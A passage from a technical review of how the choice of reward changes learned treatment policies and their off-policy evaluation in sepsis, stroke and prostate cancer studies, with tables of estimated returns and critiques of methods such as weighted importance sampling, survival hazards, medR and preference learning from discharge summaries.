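Doses can also stay much the same when the reward changes. In *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, Yu and Huang (2023) trained seven policies on 14,012 patients from MIMIC-III, with rewards made from three pairs of measurements. Two pairs came from the Sepsis-3 criteria. One was the SOFA score and its short bedside version, quick SOFA, and the other was blood pressure and lactate. The third pair was blood oxygen and clotting time, the best predictors of death in a decision-tree model. The algorithm adjusted the weights within each reward during training.

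| Measurements in the reward | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|
| SOFA and quick SOFA | 14.5% |
| Blood pressure and lactate | 17.2% |
| Oxygen and clotting time | 14.7% |
| SOFA scores, blood pressure and lactate | 14.1% |
| SOFA scores, oxygen and clotting time | 13.9% |
| Blood pressure, lactate, oxygen and clotting time | 11.3% |
| All six | 12.2% |
| Clinicians' treatment | 14.5% |

Estimated mortality differs by almost six percentage points between the best and worst rewards, but all seven policies favoured the same treatment, a medium dose of both fluid and vasopressors. They may have differed in their less common choices. The mortality figures may also vary for reasons unrelated to treatment. Yu and Huang describe a single curve for converting each policy's return into a death rate, although returns under the seven rewards are not in the same units. The pattern of results is also odd.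 The reward based on blood pressure and lactate gives the worst result, but adding oxygen and clotting time, which on their own do no better than clinicians, gives the best.

The doses Yu and Huang report are hard to reconcile with other work on the same database. They found that clinicians most often gave high doses of both treatments, and that the learned policies used 40 per cent less fluid and 35 per cent less vasopressor. Lu and colleagues, who also used one-hour steps, found that clinicians gave no vasopressor 84 per cent of the time. The two teams must have prepared the data or defined the dose levels very differently, and the resulting difference is larger than any either team produced by changing the reward.

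### Newer algorithms

A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that repeats all five of these comparisons with a newer algorithm, but two studies repeat parts of them. One, by Sun and Tang, compares step lengths. Their policies trained on one-, two- and four-hour steps behaved similarly on four-hour records, but only when a fixed model of clinicians' practice guided the training. Keeping a policy close to that practice, as their algorithm does, may therefore make it less sensitive to design choices.

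Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing the effect of the reward alone, in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*. They trained policies under four rewards on 25,370 intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, and kept everything else the same. Their algorithm uses conservative Q-learning, which lowers the Q-values of treatments that the data don't support.

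Tan and colleagues measured how far each patient's actual doses were from a policy's recommendations, rather than comparing returns. They then related this distance to the patient's outcome and total treatment, adjusting for age and severity. The table shows the change in each for every standard deviation increase in distance.

| Reward | Odds of death in hospital | Fluid per four-hour step |
|---|---|---|
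| Survival alone | × 1.65 | +18 mL |
| SOFA, lactate and survival | × 1.65 | +17 mL |
| NEWS2 and survival | × 1.36 | +32 mL |
| Learned from discharge summaries | × 1.62 | +61 mL |
| None (random doses) | × 0.99 | +15 mL |

The patients and their actual doses are the same in every row, so the results can differ only if the policies recommended different doses. Adding SOFA and lactate to survival made almost no difference, but the reward based on NEWS2, the early warning score, made more. A likely reason is that the NEWS2 reward penalizes a death no more than one step with the worst possible score, so survival counts for relatively little.

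Tan and colleagues conclude that the reward learned from discharge summaries leads to lighter treatment than the survival reward does. This is plausible because patients whose doctors departed from a light policy would tend to have received more fluid. But it is an inference from the regressions, since the paper charts doses for clinicians and the learned reward but not for the survival reward. The distances also can't show that lighter treatment is better, because the adjustment may not fully remove the effect of how ill the patients were.

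They report one policy for each reward, so some of the differences between the policies may come from the random starting point, which markedly affected doses in the earlier experiment. Training several policies under each reward would show how much of the difference comes from the starting point.

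## Does changing the reward change which policy ranks first?

The policy that ranks first often changes with the reward, but errors in off-policy evaluation can change the ranking too. The two causes are hard to separate in studies of hospital records. A simulation of prostate cancer treatment avoids this problem, because researchers can run each policy on the simulated patients and count the results.

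### Ten policies under three rewards

Luo and colleagues scored ten sepsis policies on nine metrics, in 13 groups of patients from MIMIC-III, under three rewards and with five random seeds. That makes 10 × 9 × 13 × 3 × 5 = 17,550 evaluations. Four of the policies came from reinforcement learning:

- Deep Q-network (DQN) learns Q-values by the usual backward recursion and picks the treatment with the highest one, with nothing to keep it close to clinicians' practice.
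- Conservative Q-learning (CQL) does the same but lowers the Q-values of treatments that the records don't support.
- Implicit Q-learning (IQL) learns values only from treatments in the records, then favours those that turned out better than expected.
- Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) considers only treatments that clinicians were reasonably likely to give.

A fifth policy imitates clinicians by predicting the dose they would give, without using a reward. The other five are naive rules that ignore the patient's condition. One gives no drugs, one gives the maximum of both drugs, and one chooses at random between those two options. Another picks any of the 25 treatments at random, and the last picks treatments at random with the same frequencies as in the training records.

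Two of the rewards are the ±100 survival reward and the SOFA-and-lactate reward with ±15 for survival. The third uses the National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2), which hospital staff calculate from vital signs such as breathing rate, blood pressure and temperature. At each four-hour step, it gives

r = −N − D

N is the NEWS2 score rescaled to 0–1. D is 1 at the last step if the patient dies and 0 otherwise.

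Luo and colleagues treat the rescaled score as a probability of death and argue that this removes the need to tune weights. But the formula still contains a weight, since they could have set the penalty for death at 10 instead of 1. If the rescaling divides the score by its maximum of 20, then with their discount factor of 0.99, a score one point higher throughout an 18-step record lowers the return by 0.83, almost as much as the 0.84 for a death at the last step. An early death also stops the penalties, as it does under the negative SOFA reward.

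Five of the nine metrics use the reward: weighted importance sampling, three variants of it, and a doubly robust estimate. One variant averages over resampled sets of patients (bootstrapping), one caps large weights, and one does both. The other four measure agreement with clinicians. Two give the typical difference between the policy's fluid and vasopressor doses and the clinicians', and two are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and rise as the policy's dose levels match the clinicians' more closely.

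A policy earns a "win" when its average over the five seeds is the best on one metric, for one patient group, under one reward. The published results for the whole test set give these winners:

| Metric | Survival | SOFA, lactate and survival | NEWS2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted importance sampling | CQL | recorded frequencies | recorded frequencies |
| The same, bootstrapped | CQL | random doses | DQN |
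| The same, capped | CQL | recorded frequencies | recorded frequencies |
| The same, bootstrapped and capped | CQL | imitation | DQN |
| Doubly robust | DQN | DQN | DQN |
| Fluid error | imitation | imitation | CQL |
| Vasopressor error | four-way tie | imitation | CQL |
| F1, by patient | IQL | imitation | IQL |
| F1, by decision | IQL | imitation | IQL |

CQL won most often under the survival reward and DQN under the NEWS2 reward. Under the SOFA reward, imitation won more often than any reinforcement-learning policy. Luo and colleagues conclude that no algorithm is consistently superior across rewards.

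Counting wins exaggerates these differences. CQL's four wins under the survival reward come from four versions of one estimator applied to the same patients, so they are closer to one win than four. Four of imitation's five wins under the SOFA reward are for agreement with clinicians, which it was trained to achieve. Imitation also beat all four reinforcement-learning policies on every version of importance sampling under that reward, but random dosing beat them on every version too.

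### Random doses that outscore doctors

Luo and colleagues included the naive rules as a check on the estimators. Clinicians should do better than a rule that ignores the patient, so if an estimate ranks such a rule above them, the estimator is probably at fault. The table compares the clinicians' actual average return with the estimates from weighted importance sampling.

| Policy | Survival | SOFA, lactate and survival | NEWS2 |
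|---|---|---|---|
| **Clinicians (actual)** | **61.54** | **9.47** | **−4.39** |
| Random doses | 86.80 | 16.26 | −3.84 |
| Recorded frequencies | 86.87 | 16.43 | −3.78 |
| No drugs | 84.29 | 13.34 | −4.58 |
| No drugs or maximum doses | 84.29 | 13.34 | −4.58 |
| Maximum doses | −89.05 | −12.25 | −4.62 |
| Imitation | 86.66 | 15.49 | −4.22 |
| DQN | 87.62 | 12.41 | −3.79 |
| CQL | 89.37 | 13.84 | −4.10 |
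| IQL | 84.29 | 10.24 | −5.83 |
| BCQ | 84.29 | 13.34 | −4.58 |

Random doses outscore clinicians under all three rewards, and never giving either drug also outscores them under the survival reward. The worst case is a group of patients whose NEWS2 scores rose fast and steadily. The clinicians' return in this group was 23.0, while the rule that chooses at random between no drugs and maximum doses had an estimated return of 94.8, the highest of all ten policies.

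The doubly robust estimates fail differently, ranking clinicians above all ten policies under the survival reward and below all ten under the NEWS2 reward. Under the survival reward, the estimates lie between −0.95 and −0.35, far below the clinicians' 61.54. Even imitation gets −0.54, although a policy that copies clinicians should score roughly what they scored. Under the NEWS2 reward, the estimates lie between −1.55 and −0.14, all above the clinicians' score.

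Luo and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the importance weights, which divide by the estimated probability that clinicians would give each dose. Small probabilities produce the largest weights, and the model of clinicians' behaviour was least accurate when probabilities were small. If the true probability of a dose is 5 per cent and the model estimates 1 per cent, the patient's weight is five times too large, and such errors multiply over the steps of a stay. The team recalibrated the model to match observed frequencies more closely, but this pushed more of the probabilities towards 0 and 1, and some naive rules still outscored clinicians under every reward.

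The reward can also affect how well the estimator works. With the survival and SOFA rewards, the largest errors in the estimated Q-values clustered around 100 and 15, the sizes of the final rewards, which suggests that the value model could not predict which patients would die. The NEWS2 reward produced no such cluster.

In the doctoral thesis *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record*, Luo (2025) repeats the case for naive baselines and uses the same check to choose an estimator for a study of insulin doses. An estimator that fails the check is suspect, but one that passes may still rank two serious policies in the wrong order.

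Tan and colleagues also used random doses as a sanity check. Fluid use rose nearly as much with distance from the random doses as with distance from the survival-trained policy, so their fluid result is weak evidence about what that policy recommends.

### Estimates that rest on one patient

In the table above, the no-drugs rule, the rule that chooses between no drugs and maximum doses, and BCQ all have estimates of 84.29, 13.34 and −4.58. With a discount factor of 0.99, a survivor with an 18-step record has a survival return of 100 × 0.99¹⁷, which is 84.29. Many patients could share that return, but probably not the other two as well. The most likely explanation is that one such patient has nearly all the weight for all three policies.

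Similarly, the estimate of 86.87 for the recorded-frequencies rule equals 100 × 0.99¹⁴, the return of a survivor with a 15-step record. Bootstrapping, which leaves any given patient out of some resampled sets, lowered this rule's estimate to 54.6.

If this explanation is right, comparing BCQ with IQL means comparing two patients. Both patients survived after 18 steps, so the policies tie under the survival reward. BCQ scores higher under the other two rewards, presumably because its patient had better measurements along the way. The reward changes the ranking here, but two patients can't establish which policy is better.

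The maximum-dose rule shows a weakness of the NEWS2 reward. Under the survival reward, the rule's estimate is 173 points below that of the no-drugs rule, because the patients weighted most heavily in the estimate died. Under the NEWS2 reward, the gap is only 0.04. A researcher who used only the NEWS2 reward would see almost no difference between an estimate based on deaths and one based on survival.

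### Separating the reward from noise

Some differences between the policies are too large for the random seed to explain. The table gives each policy's F1 score by patient, and the standard deviation of these scores between seeds was at most about 0.02.

| Policy | Survival (±100) | SOFA, lactate and survival (±15) | NEWS2 (−1 for death) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| CQL | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
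| IQL | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| BCQ | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Imitation | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.31 |

DQN and CQL clearly learned different policies under the NEWS2 reward, and they moved in opposite directions. For CQL, the cause may be the size of the rewards rather than what they measure. CQL's training balances errors in the Q-values against a penalty for favouring unsupported treatments, and Luo and colleagues tried the same three penalty strengths under every reward. Errors are much smaller when rewards are near 1 than when they are near 100, so the same penalty has more influence and keeps CQL closer to clinicians' choices. Consistent with this, CQL's agreement with clinicians rises as the rewards shrink. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant leaves the true ranking of policies unchanged, but it can change which policy CQL learns. Luo and colleagues did not rescale a reward to test this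 explanation.

Imitation uses no reward, so the change in its score between the two rewards gives a rough measure of the noise. Its F1 score rose from 0.31 under the survival reward to 0.34 under the SOFA reward, while IQL's stayed at 0.32. Imitation therefore overtook IQL on both F1 metrics for reasons unrelated to the reward.

The change in ranking between CQL and DQN is also uncertain in the whole test set. Under the survival reward, CQL leads by 1.75 on weighted importance sampling, but each policy's estimates have a standard deviation of about 3 across seeds. Under the NEWS2 reward, DQN leads by 0.31, and CQL's standard deviation is 1.43.

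The 12 smaller patient groups are a better test because they contain different patients. Luo and colleagues grouped patients by how fast and how steadily their NEWS2 scores changed during the stay. The next table shows how often each policy had the highest weighted importance sampling estimate.

| Ranked first | Survival | SOFA, lactate and survival | NEWS2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 6 | 4 | 3 |
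| DQN | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| A naive rule | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Tie | 1 | 1 | 0 |

DQN does well under the NEWS2 reward in most groups, so chance is a less likely explanation. Imitation never ranks first alone, even under the SOFA reward, so its lead in the whole test set does not carry over to this estimator. However, naive rules rank first in 10 of the 36 comparisons. DQN's estimates under the NEWS2 reward are also especially unreliable, because it rarely chose the doses that clinicians gave, so few patients can have had much weight in them.

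Rankings can change even when the reward stays the same. Luo's thesis tests algorithms in four simulators, two for cancer and one each for sepsis and blood sugar control. Luo made the simulations harder by varying how patients responded to drugs, adding measurement noise and removing some readings. In all four, the algorithm that ranked first in the simplest version did not rank first in the hardest.

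### Learned treatment against doctors

Many papers simply compare one learned policy with the doctors in the records. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, tried 14 rewards for choosing clot-preventing drugs after a stroke, using data on 44,894 patients from a Korean registry. The main outcome was the patient's score three months later on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 for no symptoms to 6 for death.

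The standard reward subtracts one-sixth of this score and a further 0.3 for death, and adds 0.1 for a very good recovery. A second version also penalises early deterioration in hospital. For a third version, Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's score from their condition on arrival and rewarded only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. The last version in the table makes the same adjustment to early deterioration.

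| Reward | Learned policy's estimated advantage | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0069 | 0.048 |
| Standard, with early deterioration | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Outcome compared with prediction | 0.0033 | 0.132 |
| Outcome and deterioration compared with predictions | 0.0025 | 0.291 |

Rhee argues that the first two rewards confound treatment with severity. Sicker patients receive more intensive treatment and have worse outcomes, which can look like an effect of the drugs in the evaluation.

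Subtracting the prediction should not change the true gap between the learned policy and the doctors. The prediction depends only on the patient's condition on arrival, so subtracting it changes the value of every policy by the same amount, as potential-based shaping does. Part of the learned policy's apparent advantage was therefore probably an estimation error that the adjustment reduced. However, the adjusted rewards also drop the separate terms for death and very good recovery, which could change the true gap.

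All four advantages are tiny. Even the largest equals only about 0.06 points on the Rankin scale if it comes entirely from that score. The estimates also differ less than the p-values suggest, because the 95 per cent interval for the standard reward, 0.0001 to 0.014, includes both adjusted results. The p-values may be too small, since they come from 15 evaluations that reuse the same patients. Still, a paper that used only the second reward could report a highly significant improvement over doctors, while one that used only the fourth would report no clear benefit.

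### Prostate cancer in simulation

A simulation with known equations removes the need for off-policy evaluation. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated the treatment of metastatic prostate cancer with abiraterone. The drug suppresses sensitive cancer cells, which compete with resistant ones for space and nutrients, so continuous treatment eventually lets the resistant cells take over. Adaptive therapy pauses the drug early enough for sensitive cells to survive and hold the resistant ones back.

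AT50, an existing adaptive rule, bases treatment on prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a blood marker of tumour size. It pauses treatment when PSA falls below half its starting level and resumes when PSA returns to the starting level. A pilot trial tested the rule in 17 patients.

Xie and colleagues trained a policy that decides each month whether to treat, using the patient's whole history of PSA readings and treatment. Every policy had to treat at the first visit and whenever PSA was at or above its starting value. The reward was 1 for each month completed before the cancer progressed, so the return was the number of those months, up to 65.

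They defined progression as growth of the tumour to 120 per cent of its starting size, whether or not the patient was on the drug. They also tried a definition from an earlier study by Browning and colleagues, which counts progression only if the tumour is above that limit and still growing during treatment. The table gives the average number of months without progression for 1,000 virtual patients.

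| Policy | Progression counts at any time | Progression counts only during treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous treatment | 15.81 | 15.81 |
| AT50 | 29.58 | 52.60 |
| Withhold treatment whenever permitted | not reported | 53.79 |
| Learned policy | 50.35 | 53.79 |

Changing the reward definition cuts the learned policy's lead over AT50 from 20.8 months to 1.2 and ties it with a rule that needs no learning. Variation between training runs is too small to explain this, since three runs gave between 50.32 and 50.40 months under the first definition and 53.79 each time under the second.

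The difference arises because doctors measure PSA only once a month. During a break, a tumour can grow from just below its starting size to more than 120 per cent of that size before the next visit. The first definition counts this as progression, but the second does not if the doctor restarts the drug and the tumour then shrinks. Under the second definition, delaying treatment therefore carries no penalty until treatment becomes compulsory.

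When the PSA readings contained random errors of up to about 20 per cent, both policies did much worse under the first definition, but the learned policy kept most of its lead over AT50. The learned policy fell to 32.96 months and AT50 to 16.46.

Xie and colleagues prefer the first definition because a tumour of that size would count as progression if the patient were on treatment. They add that the second definition makes it impossible to assess the benefit of adapting treatment to PSA. That is a good reason not to compare algorithms with it, but it isn't a medical reason to reject it. A doctor who accepts some growth during a break, provided the drug still works, could reasonably conclude that the simple rule is enough. It would help to know how the simple rule performs under the first definition, since it might achieve part of the learned policy's improvement over AT50 without any learning.

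The simulation's equations come from the PSA records of only 32 patients, so the number of months may not carry over to real patients. But both columns use the same equations and patients, so the change in the lead must come from the reward definition.

### What a paper with one reward leaves out

Researchers usually choose one reward before training, and the results table compares algorithms or estimators under that reward alone. The confidence intervals may cover variation between patients or training runs, but they don't cover how much the results would have changed under another reward, and readers can't estimate this from the table.

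The experiments above show how much readers can miss when a study reports results under only one definition. Three teams using the same records and counting wins in the same way could honestly recommend CQL, DQN and imitation if each chose a different one of the three rewards. Xie and colleagues reported both definitions of progression. If they had reported only the first, readers would have seen a lead of almost 21 months without learning that it depended on how the study counted growth during a break.

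Researchers may report a single reward because they copied a published formula to keep their work comparable, or because they think only one outcome matters. Reporting one reward is therefore not evidence that they tried several and published the one that made the policy look best.

If a team fixes one reward in advance, a valid significance test keeps its stated error rate, although the conclusion may not hold under another reward. Trying 14 rewards and reporting only the best result makes false positives more common. If the learned policy is no better than doctors and each test has a 2.5 per cent chance of wrongly favouring it, the chance that at least one of 14 independent tests will do so is about 30 per cent. The chance would be lower in practice because tests on the same patients tend to agree.

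To prove that researchers chose a reward because it made their policy look better than clinicians, a reader would need evidence from outside the results table, such as a registered plan that names a different reward, or earlier code and unpublished results that show which rewards the team discarded. Raghu and colleagues and the 2022 sepsis paper both report trying several settings, which shows that the researchers tuned their rewards but not that they chose the final values for that reason.

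## Should the reward be survival, physiology or something learned from data?

Researchers disagree about whether to reward survival alone, improvements in physiology, or something learned from doctors' decisions and notes. A policy's estimated return can't show which reward is best, because calculating it requires choosing a reward first. Supporters of each option need a measure that doesn't depend on the reward they chose, but most of the measures they use overlap with it.

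A team can train a policy with a physiological reward and still use survival as the evaluation endpoint, the outcome on which it compares finished policies. Some arguments for a particular reward concern only what helps an algorithm learn, while others concern what treatment should achieve.

### Survival alone

Patients care about survival for its own sake, and it is hard to misstate. A survival reward needs no weights, only a date at which to count deaths. Improving a blood test result does not increase this reward unless it also improves survival.

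The usual objection to rewarding only survival is that the reward is sparse, meaning it is zero at almost every step. Nanayakkara (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning For Survival*, accepts that such a reward makes clinical sense. But learning from it takes a lot of data, and a fixed set of hospital records is unlikely to cover the variety of patients with sepsis.

Survival is also a noisy reward. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, argue that a robust patient may survive poor treatment, while a very ill one may die despite the best care. The algorithm then rewards or penalises doses that made no difference. Because of this noise, even a randomised trial would need about 6,000 patients on each dose for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 20 and 18 per cent mortality. The sepsis studies typically have about 20,000 patients, spread over 25 treatments and many patient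 states.

Supporters of survival can argue that noise is a reason to collect more data rather than change the goal, because luck averages out with enough patients. But the effect of severity does not average out. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, found that learned policies were biased against aggressive treatment because healthier patients receive less treatment and survive more often. They reduced this bias by redefining the states so that patients in the same state had received similar treatment. Changing the reward to physiology would probably not have removed the bias, since the sickest patients' measurements also tend to get worse.

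As evidence for their reward, Xu and colleagues report that, among sepsis patients who survived, a policy trained on it chose the same treatment as clinicians 27.7 per cent of the time, compared with 25.4 per cent for a policy trained on survival. But this measure conflicts with their argument that robust patients can survive poor care. If they can, matching the care that survivors received is weak evidence of good treatment.

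### Physiology

A dense reward gives the algorithm a number at every step. Blood pressure or lactate can respond to a dose within hours, long before anyone knows whether the patient will live. Doctors also work towards short-term goals like these.

Liu and colleagues measured the effect of adding a dense reward, using 21,189 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III. One version gave +1 for discharge and −1 for death. The other also gave a reward at each four-hour step for any fall in the predicted probability of death. Their prediction model was fairly good. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it assigned the higher risk to the one who died about 85 per cent of the time.

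The added reward lowered the average recommended fluid dose from 485 to 419 mL per four hours and brought the policy closer to clinical practice. The share of clinicians' decisions that the algorithm rated significantly worse than its own choice fell from 69.9 per cent with the survival reward alone to 64.0 per cent with the added reward. This closer match is not independent support for the dense reward. Clinicians pursue short-term stability, so a policy rewarded for it should resemble their practice more, whether or not patients benefit.

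The main objection to physiological rewards is that they rely on a surrogate outcome, a measurement that stands in for what matters to the patient. Komorowski and colleagues warned that improving such a measurement can worsen long-term survival. Nanayakkara adds that most intermediate rewards are ad hoc, and that researchers typically don't check whether maximising their discounted sum is a reasonable clinical goal. The unexplained weights in the SOFA-and-lactate formula support this criticism.

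A fair test would train policies on both kinds of reward and judge them on survival. When Kondrup and colleagues did this for ventilation, adding the dense reward barely raised the survival score. Survival is a hard test for the dense reward because the other policy was trained on survival. The result suggests that the dense reward did no harm in ventilation, but it is weak evidence of a benefit.

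### Survival without a fixed discount factor

Nanayakkara proposes a way to keep survival as the goal while giving the algorithm information at every step. The method starts with the hazard, h(s, a), the probability that a patient in state s who receives treatment a will die during the next step. The probability of surviving the whole stay is the product of the probabilities of surviving each step. If the hazard is 1 per cent in the first hour, 3 per cent in the second and 2 per cent in the third, the patient's chance of surviving all three is 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.98, or about 94 per cent.

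The Q-value then becomes a probability of leaving intensive care alive:

Q(s, a) = [1 − h(s, a)] × (average over next states of the highest Q-value there)

The value is 1 if the patient is discharged and 0 if the patient dies. This is ordinary Q-learning with a reward of 1 for discharge, except that the probability of surviving each step replaces the fixed discount factor. A dangerous hour therefore reduces the value of later discharge more than a safe hour does. Nanayakkara proves that the values converge to a single solution as long as the hazard never falls to zero before discharge.

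The attraction is that a doctor could read a Q-value of 0.9 as a 90 per cent chance of survival. This reading depends on two details of the method:

- **Deaths may count twice.** The formula is correct if the average covers only patients who live through the step. But the training rule also assigns 0 to recorded deaths, so each death can lower the value through both the hazard and the average. If 10 per cent of patients die in the next hour and the rest leave intensive care, the true value is 0.90, while the printed rule gives 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81.
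- **The hazards may be too high.** Only 0.07 per cent of the hourly states were deaths, so Nanayakkara showed the hazard model many more of them. The sampling scheme implies that deaths made up at least 5 per cent of its training examples, and the paper describes no correction for this.

The values could still rank treatments correctly, but they are not reliable as probabilities.

Nanayakkara tested the method on 18,472 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, of whom 1,828 died, and compared it with a reward of +1 for discharge and −1 for death. When each method's values were rescaled from 0 to 1, the median value under the discharge-or-death reward was still above 0.75 for patients in the last 24 hours before death. The new method separated survivors from non-survivors much better, but its hazard model had learned to predict deaths, so better separation was likely even if the recommended treatment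 was no better.

The policy recommended neither fluid nor vasopressors in 59.9 per cent of states, while clinicians gave neither in 27.8 per cent. In patients who later died, it recommended vasopressors less often as death approached. Clinicians also gave them less often, whereas the policy learned from the ordinary reward recommended them more often. Clinicians may stop vasopressors because a family has chosen to end intensive treatment, but the algorithm had no information about such decisions, and Nanayakkara does not explain the similarity. The paper does not claim that the new policy is better than clinicians or earlier policies.

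Nanayakkara also observes that survivors' outcomes differ, since many return to hospital or have a shortened life expectancy. Yet the method avoids arbitrary weights by counting only survival to discharge, so it gives every discharge the same value of 1.

### medR: a reward written by a language model

Xu and colleagues leave survival out of the reward formula but use it to help choose among candidate rewards. Their system, medR, uses a large language model to write these candidates based on physiology. They tested medR on 7,501 patients with sepsis, 2,168 on ventilators and 857 receiving renal replacement therapy for failing kidneys.

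In the first stage, the language model selects measurements using summary statistics for each one, including how often the value is missing and how strongly it correlates with death and with treatment. Xu and colleagues prompt the model to choose seven measurements and avoid any that mainly reflect what doctors did. They repeat this several times, keep the measurements that receive enough votes, and ask clinicians to check them. Their sample formula for sepsis uses six: SOFA, lactate, base excess (a measure of acid in the blood), urine output, blood pressure and heart rate.

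In the second stage, the language model writes computer code for a reward of this form:

r = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) − λC(a)

Φ is a potential that measures the patient's health, C is a cost that rises with the dose, and λ sets the weight of that cost. The potential is

Φ = time decay × Σ (weight × health score × freshness)

The health score is highest when a measurement is normal. In the sepsis sample, blood pressure scores 1 at 75 mm Hg and 0.61 at 57 or 93. Freshness falls as a reading ages, so a six-hour-old reading counts 37 per cent as much as a new one. The time decay halves the potential every 48 hours to discourage long stays.

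The first two terms of the reward have the form of potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged when added to an existing reward. This reward has no survival term, so the potential and the dose penalty alone determine which policy is best.

The third stage chooses among many candidate formulas by three criteria:

- **Survival:** patients with higher total rewards should be more likely to live and to have a stable SOFA score.
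- **Confidence:** total rewards should be lower for patients with older measurements.
- **Competence:** total rewards should be higher when physiology improves with little treatment.

An algorithm finds the formulas that no other candidate beats on all three criteria, and Xu and colleagues choose the one closest to the ideal. Oddly, the survival criterion as printed gives credit when the SOFA score stays close to its starting value, so a patient who improves from 10 to 4 loses credit, as does one who gets worse.

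Mortality influences medR through both the correlations in the prompts and the survival criterion. Xu and colleagues show that patients with higher total rewards died less often, but they had chosen the formula partly for that property. Their tests of removing parts of the system have the same limitation, because they score the results on the three criteria used to select the formula.

### Under which reward did medR win?

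Xu and colleagues used weighted importance sampling to score every policy under a single separate reward produced by DeepSeek-R1, a language model they used neither to train medR nor as a competitor. This is fairer than scoring each policy on its own formula. The table gives the estimated returns, and higher (less negative) numbers are better.

| Policy | Sepsis | Ventilation | Renal replacement |
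|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | −54.50 | −56.94 | −87.61 |
| Trained on survival alone | −45.34 | −31.06 | −34.95 |
| Trained on physiology alone | −13.12 | −24.97 | −38.97 |
| Trained on survival and physiology | −17.73 | −24.30 | −35.57 |
| Trained on credit shared out by a language model | −17.86 | −20.72 | −38.98 |
| medR, using GPT-4 | −12.37 | −18.96 | −34.73 |

In the fifth row, a language model read each patient's course and outcome, then divided a total of +15 or −15 among the steps it rated most important.

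Xu and colleagues report that medR scores 77.3, 66.7 and 60.3 per cent above clinicians on the three tasks. These percentages depend on where the scoring reward sets zero. Adding 100 to every return would raise the sepsis figure to 93 per cent without changing any treatment.

The comparison with other rewards is more informative, and the results are much closer. medR's 95 per cent interval overlaps with that of the best competing reward in all three tasks. In renal replacement, the policy trained on survival alone scores −34.95 and the one trained on medR scores −34.73, with intervals more than 30 points wide. That result does not support the case against survival rewards.

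The survival-trained policy scores far worse in sepsis, but the interpretation depends on how DeepSeek-R1's reward was defined. If that reward favoured normal measurements and light treatment, as medR does, it would put a survival-trained policy at a disadvantage however many patients the policy saved. Xu and colleagues do not give the formula in their account of the evaluation. The scoring reward is separate from medR's formula, but the two may reflect the same assumptions about good care because the language models behind them may have learned from similar texts.

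In the sample sepsis formula, the reward gained from treatment would rarely exceed the penalty for giving it. Physiology accounts for only a third of a potential that cannot exceed 1, so improving a patient from the worst possible health score to the best adds at most 0.33. The formula subtracts 0.5 for one hour on the top dose of both drugs and 0.375 for six hours on the lowest dose of one drug. The printed code also uses a value it never defines, so Xu and colleagues may have run a different version. Their algorithm for sepsis rules out doses that clinicians rarely gave, which would also have limited the penalty's effect.

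They report that policies trained on hand-written rewards tended to give higher doses than medR, and see this as a reason to include a penalty for treatment. A reward that penalizes each dose should produce lower doses, but that wouldn't show whether patients benefit from them.

### Learning the reward from doctors' decisions

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward that best explains doctors' choices, assuming that they were pursuing one. This reward could capture priorities that doctors act on but would struggle to write down as numbers.

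Yu and colleagues applied it to the seven-weight ventilator reward of Prasad and colleagues. They first tried a method that compares the average features of doctors' and learned treatment, but it never settled on an answer, partly because those features depended on how long patients stayed. They then used a Bayesian method, which treats a doctor as more likely to choose a treatment when its Q-value is higher:

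probability of choosing a ∝ exp[α × Q(s, a)]

The constant α sets how consistently doctors are assumed to choose the best treatment. The program proposes a set of weights, trains a policy, calculates the probability of the doctors' recorded choices under that policy, and then tries nearby weights. The search is more likely to keep weights that make the recorded choices more probable.

Equal weighting would give each component 0.14, but the program inferred weights of 0.26 for keeping vital signs in range, 0.28 for time on the ventilator and only 0.02 for the penalty when a patient is put back on it. Yet the resulting policy matched doctors' decisions 53.9 per cent of the time, against 53.5 per cent for equal weights. In a test set of 141 admissions, such a small difference is poor evidence that the program found what doctors valued, since very different rewards fit their decisions about equally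 well.

The range of allowed weights also meant that the printed formula could only reward time on the ventilator, so the result could not have shown that doctors disliked it. Yu and colleagues, however, interpret the large weight as concern about the cost of extra time.

The method also tries to maximise agreement with doctors, so agreement can test whether the reward describes existing practice but not whether the reward improves on that practice. Under the learned reward, the policy matched doctors' sedation decisions more often in less successful cases, 63.4 per cent of the time when patients needed more than one intubation compared with 44.5 per cent when they came off the ventilator successfully after one. Tan and colleagues point out that classical inverse reinforcement learning assumes doctors' decisions are close to the best possible, but in practice they often are not.

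### Learning the reward from discharge summaries

Preference-based learning needs judgements about which of two patients had the better course, and the doctors need not have treated either patient perfectly. Collecting such judgements by hand is expensive, so Tan and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B read hospital discharge summaries and score each patient's course from 1 to 5:

| Score | Course |
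|---|---|
| 1 | death after a rapid, possibly preventable decline |
| 2 | death after a long or largely irreversible illness |
| 3 | survival with severe lasting problems, or near the end of life |
| 4 | survival with partial recovery |
| 5 | survival with good recovery |

The language model also rated, from 0 to 1, how much each summary revealed about sepsis treatment. Three clinicians independently scored 150 of the summaries. The model exactly matched a clinician's score 72 per cent of the time, and two clinicians matched each other 74 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the model rates the summaries much as clinicians do, although it does not test the treatment policy.

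Tan and colleagues then trained a neural network to assign a reward to every combination of patient state and treatment. They showed it pairs of patients with different scores, and it learned to give the better course, i, a higher total reward than the worse course, j. For each pair, training reduces

w × ln{1 + exp[m − (Rᵢ − Rⱼ)]}

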